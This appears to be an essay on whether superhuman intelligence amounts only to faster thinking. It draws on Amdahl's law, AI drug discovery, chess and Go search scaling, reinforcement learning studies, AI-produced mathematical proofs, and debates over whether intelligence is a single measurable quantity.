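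*Think Twice* also argues that better thinkers need less information. In one study, half the participants recognised Napoleon in a portrait of 6 by 7 pixels. A few pixels were enough because the participants had already seen many pictures of Napoleon. They could not have learned what an unfamiliar person looked like from those pixels, so the example supports the claim less than it seems to. Still, a scientist who knows a lot about one kind of cell may need only a few measurements to understand another.

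Thinkers can also speed up the experiments. They can run many at once (a laboratory robot can test 1,536 chemicals in parallel), make them smaller, or simulate the parts that follow known laws. Engineers don't have to build a test version of every bridge, because they can calculate how it will behave, but nobody can yet calculate everything a new drug will do in a human body.

Amdahl's law can include these savings. If a better thinker reduces the time spent on experiments by a factor of k, the formula becomes

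1 / ((1 − p)/k + p/s)

*Think Twice* suggests that a higher intelligence might need only ten experiments where a lesser one needs a thousand, which would make k equal to 100 if the experiments run one after another. If half the work is thinking, a thousandfold speed-up alone doubles the project's pace, but adding k = 100 makes the project about 180 times faster. Nearly all of that gain comes from choosing better experiments. A faster thinker would probably choose somewhat better ones because it has more time to plan each, but Davis's stubborn scientist might still run a thousand wrong ones.

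### A drug found with AI

The biotechnology company Insilico Medicine, for example, used AI to develop rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, in which scar tissue gradually stiffens the lungs. One AI system picked out a protein called TNIK as a promising target, and another designed a molecule to block it. According to Insilico Medicine (2026), early drug discovery usually takes two and a half to four years, but its own projects reach a candidate drug in 12 to 18 months on average. Chemists make and test only 60 to 200 molecules for each project.

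Those small numbers support the view that good choices can replace some experiments. Insilico's founder, Alex Zhavoronkov, says the drug is "no longer only a speed story", because the AI found both a new target and a new molecule. He has an interest in saying so, but a faster search through the usual targets would not have led to TNIK.

Once Insilico has a candidate drug, it has to wait like any other company. Proffitt (2026), in *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*, quotes Zhavoronkov as saying that from then on "you're moving with the speed of traffic". In an earlier trial with 71 patients, those who took 60 milligrams of the drug once a day could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air after 12 weeks than at the start, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. In July 2026 Insilico launched the final trial, Phase 3, which will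 give 320 patients either the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks. The company expects to enrol the first patient in September 2026 and the last in November 2028, and to have the first results by December 2029 and, if all goes well, approval in September 2030.

Insilico identified TNIK at the end of 2019, so the whole process should take about 129 months. If finding the candidate took 18 of those months, an AI that found it instantly would still leave 111, and the drug would reach patients only about 16 per cent faster.

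Better thinking could shorten some of the remaining time. Enrolment will take 26 months, longer than the treatment, and with about 50 hospitals taking part, each needs to find only one patient every four months. More hospitals or better ways to find patients could speed that up. Researchers might also discover an early sign in the blood that reliably predicts how a patient's lungs will be a year later, but they would have to follow patients for a year to show that the sign was reliable, and regulators would have to accept it. Doctors can find out directly what the drug does over 52 weeks only by treating patients for that long, not by treating 52 times as many patients for one week.

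### Fields without experiments

Faster thinking should help most in mathematics, because mathematicians don't need to wait for cells or colliders. Recent results fit this expectation. RBC-Ukraine's *Прорив після 47 років пошуків* reports that AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI proved the algebraic relative of the P versus NP conjecture, which had been open since 1979, and that Tom Gur of the University of Cambridge then said decades of mathematical work had seemingly advanced in a few days. The models didn't have to wait for laboratory work, but they differ from human mathematicians in much more than speed, so the proof doesn't isolate the effect of faster thinking.

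Even in mathematics, people may have to wait for one another. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI's 166-page solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe flowing fluids. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that mathematicians believed the solution was correct but had learned very little from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said that the paper "is not written for humans" and would need serious rewriting before it could help the field.

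Suppose a machine needs three days to find a proof and mathematicians then need a year to understand it. If the machine were a thousand times faster, the mathematicians would understand the proof only about three days sooner, because a faster machine does not make people read faster. This limit applies when the aim is human understanding. Other machines could use the proof without waiting for the mathematicians.

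## What do chess programs and language models show about trading time for quality?

Letting a program run a thousand times longer has the same effect as making it a thousand times faster, as long as the problem doesn't change in the meantime. Researchers can therefore test what extra speed does for a program, though they can't speed up a person in the same way. Programmers have run such tests on chess programs for over forty years, and researchers now run them on language models. They can also switch to a better program and compare that gain with the gain from extra time.

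### Search in chess and Go

A chess program looks ahead through possible moves, the replies to them and the replies to those. It scores the positions it reaches and picks the move that leaves it best off if the opponent also plays well. With more time, it looks further ahead. Elo ratings, the scale that chess players use, measure how much this helps. A player who is d points ahead can expect to score

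1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

points per game, counting a draw as half a point. A lead of 100 points brings 64 per cent of the available points, and a lead of 200 brings 76 per cent.

In experiments published in 1982, Ken Thompson, who helped build the chess computer Belle, had versions of it play one another, each looking a different number of moves ahead. At shallow depths, looking one move further ahead, counting each side's move separately, gained roughly 200 rating points. Programs of that era needed about five or six times as long to look that extra move ahead, so each doubling of time was worth about 80 points. The gain shrank as Belle looked deeper. Modern programs follow the same pattern. Doubling their time typically adds 100 points or more in very fast games but 50 or fewer in slow ones.

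Chess is a finite game, so a program with unlimited time and memory could search it to the end and never make a mistake. In principle, all such programs therefore have the same ceiling, as Karl and Ruth do with the switches. No computer is anywhere near fast enough to reach it, so in practice it matters how much faster a program must run to make up for poorer judgement.

In 2017 the AI company DeepMind matched Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, against AlphaZero, which had learned the game by playing against itself. Stockfish examined about 70 million positions a second, roughly 875 times as many as AlphaZero's 80,000. AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. Critics complained that the settings had handicapped Stockfish, so DeepMind played another 1,000 games under fairer conditions. AlphaZero won 155 of them and lost 6. It also won matches with a tenth of Stockfish's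 time.

Stockfish scored positions with a formula that people had written and tuned. AlphaZero used a neural network that was better at estimating who was winning and which moves deserved attention. But the network needed far more arithmetic per position than the formula, and AlphaZero ran on chips designed for that arithmetic, so its computer may well have done more work per second than Stockfish's. The match therefore shows that there are better ways to use computing power than looking at more positions, but not that judgement can replace computing power. In 2020 Stockfish's developers added a small neural network to it, and the program became stronger although it examined fewer positions per second.

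DeepMind's program for the board game Go, AlphaGo Zero, offers a cleaner comparison because researchers tested the same network with and without search. With five seconds of search per move, its rating was 5,185. When it only played the move the network ranked highest, its rating was 3,055, close to that of the program that had beaten the European champion in 2015. Search therefore added 2,130 points, a gap at which the version without search would be expected to win about one game in 200,000.

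The network's judgement also came from time spent searching. During training, AlphaGo Zero searched before each move, and the network learned to predict the moves that the search chose. After millions of games, the network alone could often find moves that had previously required a search. A chess master's practice similarly turns thinking time into better judgement.

### How much search is training worth?

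Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how much search can substitute for how much training in the game of Hex. Two players place tokens on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. Jones trained about 200 networks of different sizes by AlphaZero's method and saved copies at different stages of training. On boards of up to 9 by 9 cells, he could compare them with a program that plays perfectly.

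On the largest board, ten times as much training let a network play equally well with about a fifteenth of the search. If T is the computation spent on training and S the computation spent on each move, the combinations that give equal strength follow

S ∝ T^(−1.18)

because 10^1.18 is about 15. A hundred times as much training would replace about 225 times as much search, as long as there was that much search to replace.

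Beyond some point, more search adds little. Jones also varied the search from 1 position per move to 512 without changing the networks, which is as close to a pure speed-up as an experimenter can get. Each network's strength followed an S-shaped curve, rising steeply with extra search and then levelling off. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) later fitted a formula to the earlier part of one of these curves and used it to predict the later part.

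Jones found that a player with twice its opponent's computing power won about two thirds of the time. A lottery would give the same result. If each player drew as many random numbers as it had units of computation, and the highest number won, a player with s times as many draws would win with probability

s / (s + 1)

which is two thirds when s is 2. Jones suggests that a Hex player may likewise have a pool of strategies in proportion to its computing power, though he allows that the match may be a coincidence. If he is right, more computation only buys more chances to hit on a good strategy, which is close to what people mean when they say that a machine would only do the same things faster.

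He had also wondered whether strength would jump at some point, as it might if a network suddenly learned a key idea, but it rose smoothly. Other researchers found similar growth in Connect Four and Pentago, where ratings rose in proportion to the logarithm of the training computation (*AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, 2024). But smooth ratings don't rule out sudden insights. A rating averages over many games and positions, so many small discoveries could add up to a smooth curve.

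### Two ways for a language model to use more time

Inference-time compute is the computation a trained model uses to answer, as opposed to the computation used to train it. A language model writes its output in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each. It can think for longer by writing more intermediate steps before its answer. Each step can build on the earlier ones, and the model can notice a mistake and go back.

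The other method is to make many separate attempts and select one, for example by taking the most common answer or checking each one with a program. The attempts can run at the same time on different chips, but none of them uses the others' results.

If a model has a chance p of solving a problem in one attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Averaging this over a set of problems gives a score called pass@k. As k grows, the score approaches the share of problems that the model has any real chance of solving, so it follows the same kind of curve as P(t), with attempts in place of time.

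Suppose a base model has a 2 per cent chance per attempt of solving each of 80 problems out of 100, and no chance of solving the rest. Further training raises its chance to 60 per cent on 70 of those 80 problems but lowers it to zero on the other ten.

| Attempts | Base model | After further training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 42% |
| 10 | 15% | 70% |
| 100 | 69% | 70% |
| 1,000 | 80% | 70% |

On the 70 problems that both versions can solve, training worked like a speed-up, because one attempt by the trained model achieves about as much as 45 by the base model. On the other ten problems, training made the model worse.

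### Does reinforcement learning only speed up the search?

Real models have behaved much like this invented one. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, and the training makes whatever led to correct answers more likely. This method produced the reasoning models of 2024 and 2025. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after this training on mathematics, programming and problems with images.

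The trained models solved more problems than the base models when each had one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva problem set, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 per cent more of the problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts. As training went on, the models' scores with one attempt rose, while the share of problems they could solve in 256 attempts fell.

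A base model might reach some correct answers by luck, so Yue and colleagues read its reasoning on the hardest problems it had solved from a set of school mathematics questions. In 24 of 25 cases, at least one attempt contained a valid argument. They also found that the base models were already reasonably likely to write the solutions that the trained models produced. They concluded that training had made the models find good reasoning sooner without giving them new ways to reason.

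The researchers also tested distillation, in which a model learns from solutions written by a stronger one. Distilled models often solved more problems than their base models, even when both had many attempts. The test can therefore detect when training expands the range of problems a model can solve.

Yue and colleagues acknowledge that random typing would also succeed eventually, but their base models needed only 128 or 1,024 attempts, which is a practical number. A harder problem for their conclusion is that pass@k relies on someone being able to recognise the right answer. In the example above, 1,000 attempts at one problem would produce about 20 right answers and 980 wrong ones. A programmer with a good set of tests could pick out a right one. Someone asking for medical advice could not, so for them extra attempts can't replace a model that is usually right the first time.

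On long tasks, greater reliability can also improve results more than any feasible speed-up could. A model that gets each step right 80 per cent of the time will complete a 20-step task in about 1 attempt out of 87. At 99 per cent per step, it will succeed in about 82 attempts out of 100. On a 200-step task, the more reliable model still succeeds about once in seven attempts, while the other would need more than 10^19 attempts. By the second clause of the test for better thinking, the more reliable model is the better thinker on the long task, even if the other could already do every step. This changes if the weaker model can check each step before going on, because then it only has to repeat the steps that fail.

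Other researchers have disputed the finding itself. In *ProRL* (2025), published about a month later, Liu, Diao and colleagues at the chip company Nvidia trained a small model for over 2,000 steps, much longer than usual, on a mixture of tasks including mathematics, programming and logic puzzles. The trained model succeeded on some tasks that the original failed no matter how many attempts it was allowed. The gains were largest on tasks where the original had been weakest. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) likewise argues that training can take a model beyond what its base model can do if it follows a curriculum, in which the order of the tasks is planned.

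It makes sense that the order of problems would matter. If a model solves a problem once in 100,000 attempts and training gives it 16 attempts, it will almost certainly fail every time and have no success to learn from. After practising on easier problems of the same kind, it might succeed once in ten attempts, and then the training can work. AlphaZero had a natural curriculum because it played against itself, so its opponent was always as strong as it was. It started with random moves and became far stronger than any human player. Yue and colleagues themselves call for more training and better exploration, so they and their critics disagree mainly about what reinforcement learning has done so far.

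### Searching through open problems

The same dispute returned in 2026, when language models began to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve. In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Most experts believed that the best arrangement was a kind of square grid, in which the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than n. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved this by finding arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) pairs for a fixed δ above zero. Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. The model's construction used well-known tools from algebraic number theory that nobody had expected to apply to this problem.

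The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* objected that a mathematician had got ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, a model already on sale, to reproduce the result. If an older model could do it, the new model's success might reflect how many Erdős problems OpenAI had tried, or how well it had phrased the question, rather than greater ability. A claim of new ability does need such a control, but the mathematician who ran this one already knew that a disproof existed. The new model worked without that hint, which is a large one when almost everyone expects the conjecture to be true.

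Understanding AI's *OpenAI's math breakthrough played to AI's strengths* also found no new technique in the proof. It described AI models as knowing more past work than any person and being more persistent in trying approaches that will probably fail, while people could still think more deeply about a single problem. The number theorist Arul Shankar, whom OpenAI quotes, thought the result showed original and ingenious ideas. Both views may be right, since a system can try many combinations of ideas and find an original one that joins two fields in a way nobody has before.

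By October OpenAI had tried this on about 4,000 open problems, and an unreleased model had solved at least 372 of them, or 9 per cent. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026), each solution took, on average, only about as much computing power as three hours of reasoning by OpenAI's public models. Some of the problems had stumped experts for decades. thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI* adds that most of the solutions came from a single prompt and that OpenAI could have tried much harder.

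So 9 per cent is one point on the model's curve, not its ceiling. OpenAI has not published which problems the model failed. Giving it thirty hours on each of the failed problems would show whether the curve was still rising, and by how much.

### People and AI agents with equal time

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, compared such curves for people and AI agents in its 2024 study RE-Bench. An agent here is a language model that can run programs and act on the results. The study used seven open-ended engineering tasks from AI research, such as making code run faster. 61 human experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each. With two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead. With 32 hours, divided among several attempts, the experts scored twice as high as the best agent.

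The agents could write and test a solution more than ten times as fast as the experts, so they had made many more attempts by the time the experts overtook them. Like Karl, they made most of their progress early. Their models are now two years old, and the point at which experts overtake agents will have moved a long way since.

A more recent test gave agents much more time. In a July 2026 preprint, described in R&D World's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*, researchers gave leading agents six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer the questions behind two of the researchers' own unpublished papers. The agents reviewed the literature, ran the experiments and wrote papers, which the researchers scored 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The researchers blamed, among other things, the agents' poor judgement about what is worth publishing and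 their failure to back out of dead ends. An agent that doesn't recognise a dead end will spend most of any extra time there. But two papers are a small sample, and the researchers may have scored them harshly because they knew what they themselves had found.

Two solvers given equal time can also do very different amounts of thinking. In July 2025 an OpenAI model solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Asher (2025), writing on a forum for mathematicians, noted that the model had about as much time as the students, but that nobody outside OpenAI knew how many tokens it produced per second. If it wrote a hundred times as fast as a student thinks, its nine hours were equivalent to over a month of a student's thinking.

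### Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days

Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995. In September 2026, dozens of agents running one of Anthropic's Claude models translated a simplified version of the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Mathematicians had expected this to take years, because a proof written for people skips steps and relies on centuries of earlier work that nobody had put into Lean. The agents took 11 days. According to Anthropic, they wrote about 6 billion tokens and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems that went into the final proof.

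They did not have to discover why the theorem is true, because Wiles had already done that. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London has a five-year grant to do the same job by hand. He was impressed by the result as translation but says we learn nothing about mathematics from it, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. This is perhaps the clearest example so far of a machine doing what people were already doing, only much faster.

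Even here, speed was not enough. In the first attempts, the agents lost track of what they had proved and stopped working together effectively, and running them faster would mostly have produced the same confusion sooner. They succeeded after Anthropic moved them to Prove2Me, a platform that kept a map of every statement they still had to prove and what each one depended on.

Anthropic then repeated the project with 1,000 agents, a newer model and no human guidance during the run. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, reports that the new team finished in 28.7 hours, about a ninth of the first team's time. It wrote tokens about three times as fast and needed only a third as many, so the two improvements contributed about equally. The new team needed fewer tokens partly because it started with a list of milestones and 47 lemmas (smaller results on the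 way to the theorem) that the first team had already proved.

The team wrote about 2 billion tokens in 28.7 hours, which is 19,000 a second, or 19 a second for each agent, including the time it spent waiting. In ordinary English, 19 tokens are about 15 words, and people speak two or three words a second, so each agent wrote about six times as fast as a person talks. People don't think only in words, and much of what the agents wrote was code, so the true ratio could be quite different. Still, by this measure, a single agent was nowhere near a thousand times faster than a person. The team reached thousands of times the speed of speech only because it had 1,000 members and a job it could divide among them.

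Customers can also buy extra speed for a single agent. According to thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Anthropic sells Claude Fable 5.2 at 2.5 times its normal speed for twice the price. To get better answers as well, customers have to wait for a better model or pay for more tokens.

### A conjecture open since 1991

The local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge formulated in 1991, is, roughly, that waves cannot stay extremely focused for long. OpenAI's models had no existing proof to follow when they worked on it. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, published on 26 October 2026, announced a proof. Dir.bg's *OpenAI твърди, че AI модели са решили трудни задачи* reports that the models produced it on 18 October and formalized it in Lean the next day.

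Quanta Magazine's *A Tower of Conjectures That Rests Upon a Needle* (2023) describes a tower of conjectures in which each implies the one below. The local smoothing conjecture is at the top, so proving it in every dimension proved the others too. At the bottom is the Kakeya conjecture, about sets that contain a needle pointing in every direction. Such a set can have zero volume, but the conjecture says that it must still be large by another measure, its Hausdorff dimension. In 2023 Shaoming Guo of the University of Wisconsin estimated that nearly half of the specialists he knew in this branch of mathematics were working or had worked on these problems.

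A shortage of human thinking time therefore doesn't obviously explain why the conjecture stayed open for 35 years. Some of the best people in the field had spent much of their careers on it. If more time would no longer have helped them, the AI solved a problem they couldn't have solved however long they worked. But they were still making progress. Larry Guth, Hong Wang and Ruixiang Zhang proved local smoothing in two dimensions in 2019, and Wang and Joshua Zahl proved the Kakeya conjecture in three dimensions in 2025. Mathematicians might have reached the full result in another twenty or a hundred years, in which case the AI did the same thing sooner.

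The dates are also a poor measure of how much thinking a proof took. OpenAI's model solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours, but Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that roughly 10,000 agents worked on it, at a cost of millions of dollars. If all of them worked the whole time, they put in 880,000 hours, as much as 44 mathematicians working full-time for ten years. That is a lot of work, but not obviously more than people had already put into the problem without solving it.

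Since agents and mathematicians differ in more than speed, comparing two models would be better. OpenAI could give an older model, trained before anyone had proved local smoothing, a hundred times as long to work on the conjecture. If the older model found a proof, the newer one would have been at most a hundred times faster. If it failed, we could rule out that the newer model was merely a hundred times faster, though the older one might still find a proof with even more time.

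## Is intelligence a single quantity that extends beyond the human range?

Karl and Ruth were easy to compare because they worked on one kind of problem. People who imagine a machine with an IQ of 500 mean one that is ahead of us on many kinds of problem taken together. If there is no sensible way to combine performance on them, "more intelligent than any human" has no clear meaning, and nobody can say whether the extra intelligence would be only speed.

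### Superintelligence and superpowers

Pinker thinks it makes no sense to treat intelligence as a single quantity that extends beyond the human range. In Aaronson's *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!* (2022), he defended g as a tool for studying differences between people but called it "completely irrelevant to AI". Because g only summarises how people's scores correlate, he compared it to a magazine's overall rating of a car, or an athlete's total in the pentathlon. Cars with powerful engines often have good suspension too, but the overall rating doesn't explain how an engine works, and no engineer could use it to design a supervehicle. He added that if superintelligence just meant very high IQ scores, it would have arrived in the 1970s, when a few lines of code could recall strings of digits far better than any person.

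He also compared "superintelligence" to "superpower". Anyone can define a superpower as flight, X-ray vision and enormous strength, and anyone would recognise Superman, but no single kind of body produces all those abilities. Engineers have used different technologies to build machines that fly and machines that detect X-rays, and a theory of "superpower" would not have helped them.

This is a charge of circularity. If "superintelligence" means whatever makes a machine smarter than humans in every way, then calling a machine superintelligent doesn't explain why it will outdo us in every way. The objection is fair when people use the word as an explanation, but they can also use it as a description. For example, "faster than any runner over every distance" doesn't explain how a car works, but it is true of some cars and not others.

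Aaronson replied that a concept is coherent if we could recognise an example of it, even if we can't define it. He suggested imagining someone who surpassed John von Neumann in understanding and insight by as much as von Neumann surpassed an average person. Pinker had granted that people might recognise a superintelligence, and Aaronson considered this a big concession because it left only the question of whether anyone could build one. Pinker answered that recognition is a poor standard for science. He said he could just as well claim that he would recognise a square circle, since it would have four equal sides and all its points would be the same distance from the centre.

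People can think they would recognise something impossible, such as a square circle. But logic rules out square circles, and Aaronson saw nothing in logic or physics that rules out a mind better than von Neumann's. He doubted that human brains were anywhere near the physical limit, since the width of the birth canal, for example, had restricted their size. He also imagined a nineteenth-century sceptic asking why anyone would expect one device to play music, keep a calendar, carry messages and do difficult calculations. Those tasks seem unrelated, but a computer does all of them.

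### Could g go beyond the human maximum?

Sarah Constantin, who had also written for Aaronson's blog, pointed out that Pinker himself accepts g as statistically sound, and that g correlates with physical traits such as the thickness of the brain's cortex. She argued that g may therefore measure something real that would still make sense well above the highest level any human has reached. Pinker answered that g describes differences within the narrow human range, and that psychologists have no theory that would let them extend it beyond that range.

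Which of them is right depends on why people's scores rise and fall together. Pinker guesses that g reflects the overall fitness of a person's nervous system. If so, someone who improved human neurons beyond their natural limit might raise every mental ability at once, as Constantin's argument suggests. In a machine with a different design, those abilities might not improve together. An athlete's total score in the pentathlon is informative because general fitness helps in every event, but a motorcycle could outrun every athlete and still be unable to swim.

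### Kelly's dimensions and strange intelligence

Kelly, who coined "thinkism", also argues in The Technium that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. He asks readers to rank eight animals by intelligence, including a parrot, a squirrel, an octopus and a gorilla. Nobody has evidence for a correct order, because each animal is good at different things. A squirrel can remember for years where it buried several thousand acorns, which no human could do. Kelly therefore sees intelligence as a space with many dimensions. He lists about two dozen kinds of mind that might exist, and says the easiest to imagine is a human mind that just answers faster.

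Kelly adds that engineers always face trade-offs, so a general-purpose mind can't beat specialised ones at their own jobs. Two centuries after the Industrial Revolution, no single machine outdoes an average person at everything. But the trade-off limits what a single mechanism can do, and a general system may contain many mechanisms or use specialised systems. A language model that can run a chess program, for example, can play chess as well as the program does.

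Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue against a single scale in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. Human abilities come in familiar combinations, so someone who can prove a difficult theorem can almost certainly also count the chairs in a photograph. An AI system that can prove the theorem may be unable to count the chairs, and even within one field it may combine superhuman insight with mistakes that few people would make. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call this "strange intelligence". They conclude that we can't infer from a silly mistake that a system lacks general intelligence, or from a brilliant IQ test result that it has any.

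Chilson and Schwitzgebel describe general intelligence as the ability to use information to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments. To turn that into a number, someone has to list the tasks, decide how much each one counts and choose a formula for combining the results. One reasonable model might give a system a score of 3.56, while an equally reasonable one might give it a very different score. A list of tasks that people find important would also favour people. They compare this to a dolphin blaming humans for being bad at what dolphins do.

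This is a good objection to a universal ranking of minds. It matters less when we ask whether machines will outdo us at medicine, science, war and persuasion, because that question is already about human concerns.

### Ahead on every task

Some comparisons don't depend on how much each task counts. One system dominates another if it does at least as well on every task and better on at least one. Suppose a person and two machines, Alder and Birch, take tests in proving theorems, writing software and nursing, each marked out of 100. The last four rows of the table combine their marks in different ways.

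| | Person | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proving theorems | 50 | 90 | 95 |
| Writing software | 50 | 80 | 85 |
| Nursing | 50 | 60 | 20 |
| All three count equally | 50 | 77 | 67 |
| Theorems count for 80%, the others for 10% each | 50 | 86 | 86.5 |
| Nursing counts for 80%, the others for 10% each | 50 | 65 | 34 |
| Only the lowest mark counts | 50 | 60 | 20 |

If the three tasks have weights w₁, w₂ and w₃, the machines' leads over the person are

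Alder: 40w₁ + 30w₂ + 10w₃

Birch: 45w₁ + 35w₂ − 30w₃

No weight can be negative, so Alder is always ahead. It would stay ahead even if the examiners changed the marking scale for any task, as long as better work still got a higher mark. Birch falls behind the person if nursing counts for enough, which means more than 57 per cent of the weight when the other two tasks share the rest equally.

So Alder is more intelligent than the person by any measure built from these tasks, but the size of its lead depends on how the tasks are weighted and could be anywhere from 10 to 40 points. The ranking of the two machines also depends on the weights, because Alder beats Birch only if nursing counts for more than a ninth of the total. "Smarter than any human" can therefore have a clear meaning even if "an IQ of 500" does not.

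A single exception defeats dominance, so the acorns are enough to show that people don't dominate squirrels. *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, another page from the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, agrees with critics that intelligence is not a single quantity, but points out that this did not stop humans from leaving chimpanzees far behind. Superintelligent machines could also have limits and weaknesses and still leave us behind.

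Making this comparison precise by counting weightings requires an arbitrary choice about how to divide the tasks, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel would expect. If every way of weighting the three tasks is equally likely, Birch beats the person in 82 per cent of cases, but splitting nursing into ten separate tasks would change that figure.

A better reason for ranking humans above squirrels is that some abilities can make up for the lack of others. People who can't remember thousands of hiding places can draw a map, but a squirrel that can't do algebra has no similar workaround. If Birch were good enough at engineering to build a robot that nursed well, its low mark in nursing would matter only until the robot was ready. Bostrom's idea of indirect reach is similar.

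According to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, predicted that AI's weakest abilities would improve enough within a couple of years for it to do almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer, though it would still be "jagged", or uneven. If even the weakest of those abilities rose above the human level, AI would outperform people on all of those tasks, and its unevenness would no longer affect the comparison.

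### Do AI models' scores rise together?

Researchers have looked for a common factor in AI models' test scores, much as Spearman looked for one in the scores of schoolchildren. In 2023, Ryan Burnell and colleagues analysed 29 language models on 27 tasks and found that three factors (reasoning, comprehension and basic language modelling) explained the results better than one. A year later, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac compared 591 models on 12 tests. The scores were positively correlated, and one general factor accounted for much of the pattern, though they also found a narrower factor for knowledge and reading. In 2025, Greg Burnham analysed model scores for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, and found a strong general factor and a weaker one that he called "Claudiness". Anthropic's Claude models stood out on the weaker factor because they were good at long agentic tasks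 and relatively poor at mathematics and images.

These results suggest that strong models tend to be strong at most things, as people with high IQs are. But a common factor can appear without a common ability. Among children aged 3 to 15, height and vocabulary are closely correlated because both increase with age. Similarly, newer AI models are usually trained with more computation and data than older ones, and their developers try to improve them at everything customers will pay for. Their scores in mathematics and programming would therefore rise together even if the two skills depended on separate abilities. To test for a common ability, a researcher could train a model only on mathematics and check whether its programming improved.

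### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. As the notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explain, it uses item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams in which different students answer different questions. The method gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D on the same scale. A model's expected score on a benchmark is

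1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where a controls how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. This is the same kind of formula as the one for chess ratings, with the benchmark as the opponent. If a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a is 0.1, a model at 140 should score 27 per cent, a model at 150 should score 50 per cent and a model at 160 should score 73 per cent.

A computer finds the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known results. Researchers can then compare two models that never took the same test through other models that took both tests. They can also add harder benchmarks as models improve, so the scale, unlike that of an IQ test, can extend beyond the best human performance.

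Epoch AI's scores look like IQs but are unrelated to them. Epoch AI set the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5, so, like IQ, it has no true zero.

The formula also assumes that each model has a single capability, so it would produce a number even if that assumption were false. If a model is better at some subjects than others, its number depends on which tests it took. If Alder and Birch took only the tests in theorems and software, Birch would get the higher number.

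Different measures of progress also give conflicting results. According to Epoch AI, the best score on the index began to rise 90 per cent faster in April 2024. On METR's scale, which is based on how long a task AI agents can complete, the increase was only 40 per cent and came in October. One of the four measures Epoch AI compared, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. So nobody can read the pace of "intelligence" off any one measure. The measures may still track the same thing, because a steady rise on one scale can look like an accelerating rise on another whose units are spaced differently.

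### Perplexity as an IQ for models

The question of a single scale became practical in November 2026, when Brockman and Sam Altman proposed limits on how smart superintelligence may become "relative to people" in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. The limits could rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman wrote that society would soon have to decide how much smarter than people it is comfortable with AI becoming. He and Brockman suggested perplexity, which they called "our closest approximation of model IQ", as the main measure, to be used with other tests.

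Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text. During pretraining, the first and longest stage of its training, a model learns to guess the next token in a huge collection of documents. To test it, researchers show it text that it has not seen and note the probability p that it gave to each token that actually came next. Then

log-perplexity = the average of −ln p over all the tokens

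perplexity = e^(log-perplexity)

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of ½, ½, ¼ and 1 to the four correct tokens in a text. The average of −ln p is 0.69, so the perplexity is 2. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. A lower perplexity means better predictions.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published results for the company's models on a sample of its own code. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, had a log-perplexity of about 0.99, and GPT-4 had about 0.91. A newer model, at about 0.76, began to solve open problems in mathematics. If the figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability the models assigned to the right token rose from 37 per cent for GPT-3.5 to 47 per cent for the newer model.

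Pachocki's account is the best reply to Pinker's comparison with superpowers. Engineers needed separate technologies for flight and X-ray vision, but Pachocki says the abilities of modern AI come mostly from one process, training a model to predict a very large body of data. Better prediction brought gains in conversation, reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity, although OpenAI had not designed a separate mechanism for each. In 2022 Pinker wrote that AI's successes came from engineering aimed at particular problems, but that is much less true now.

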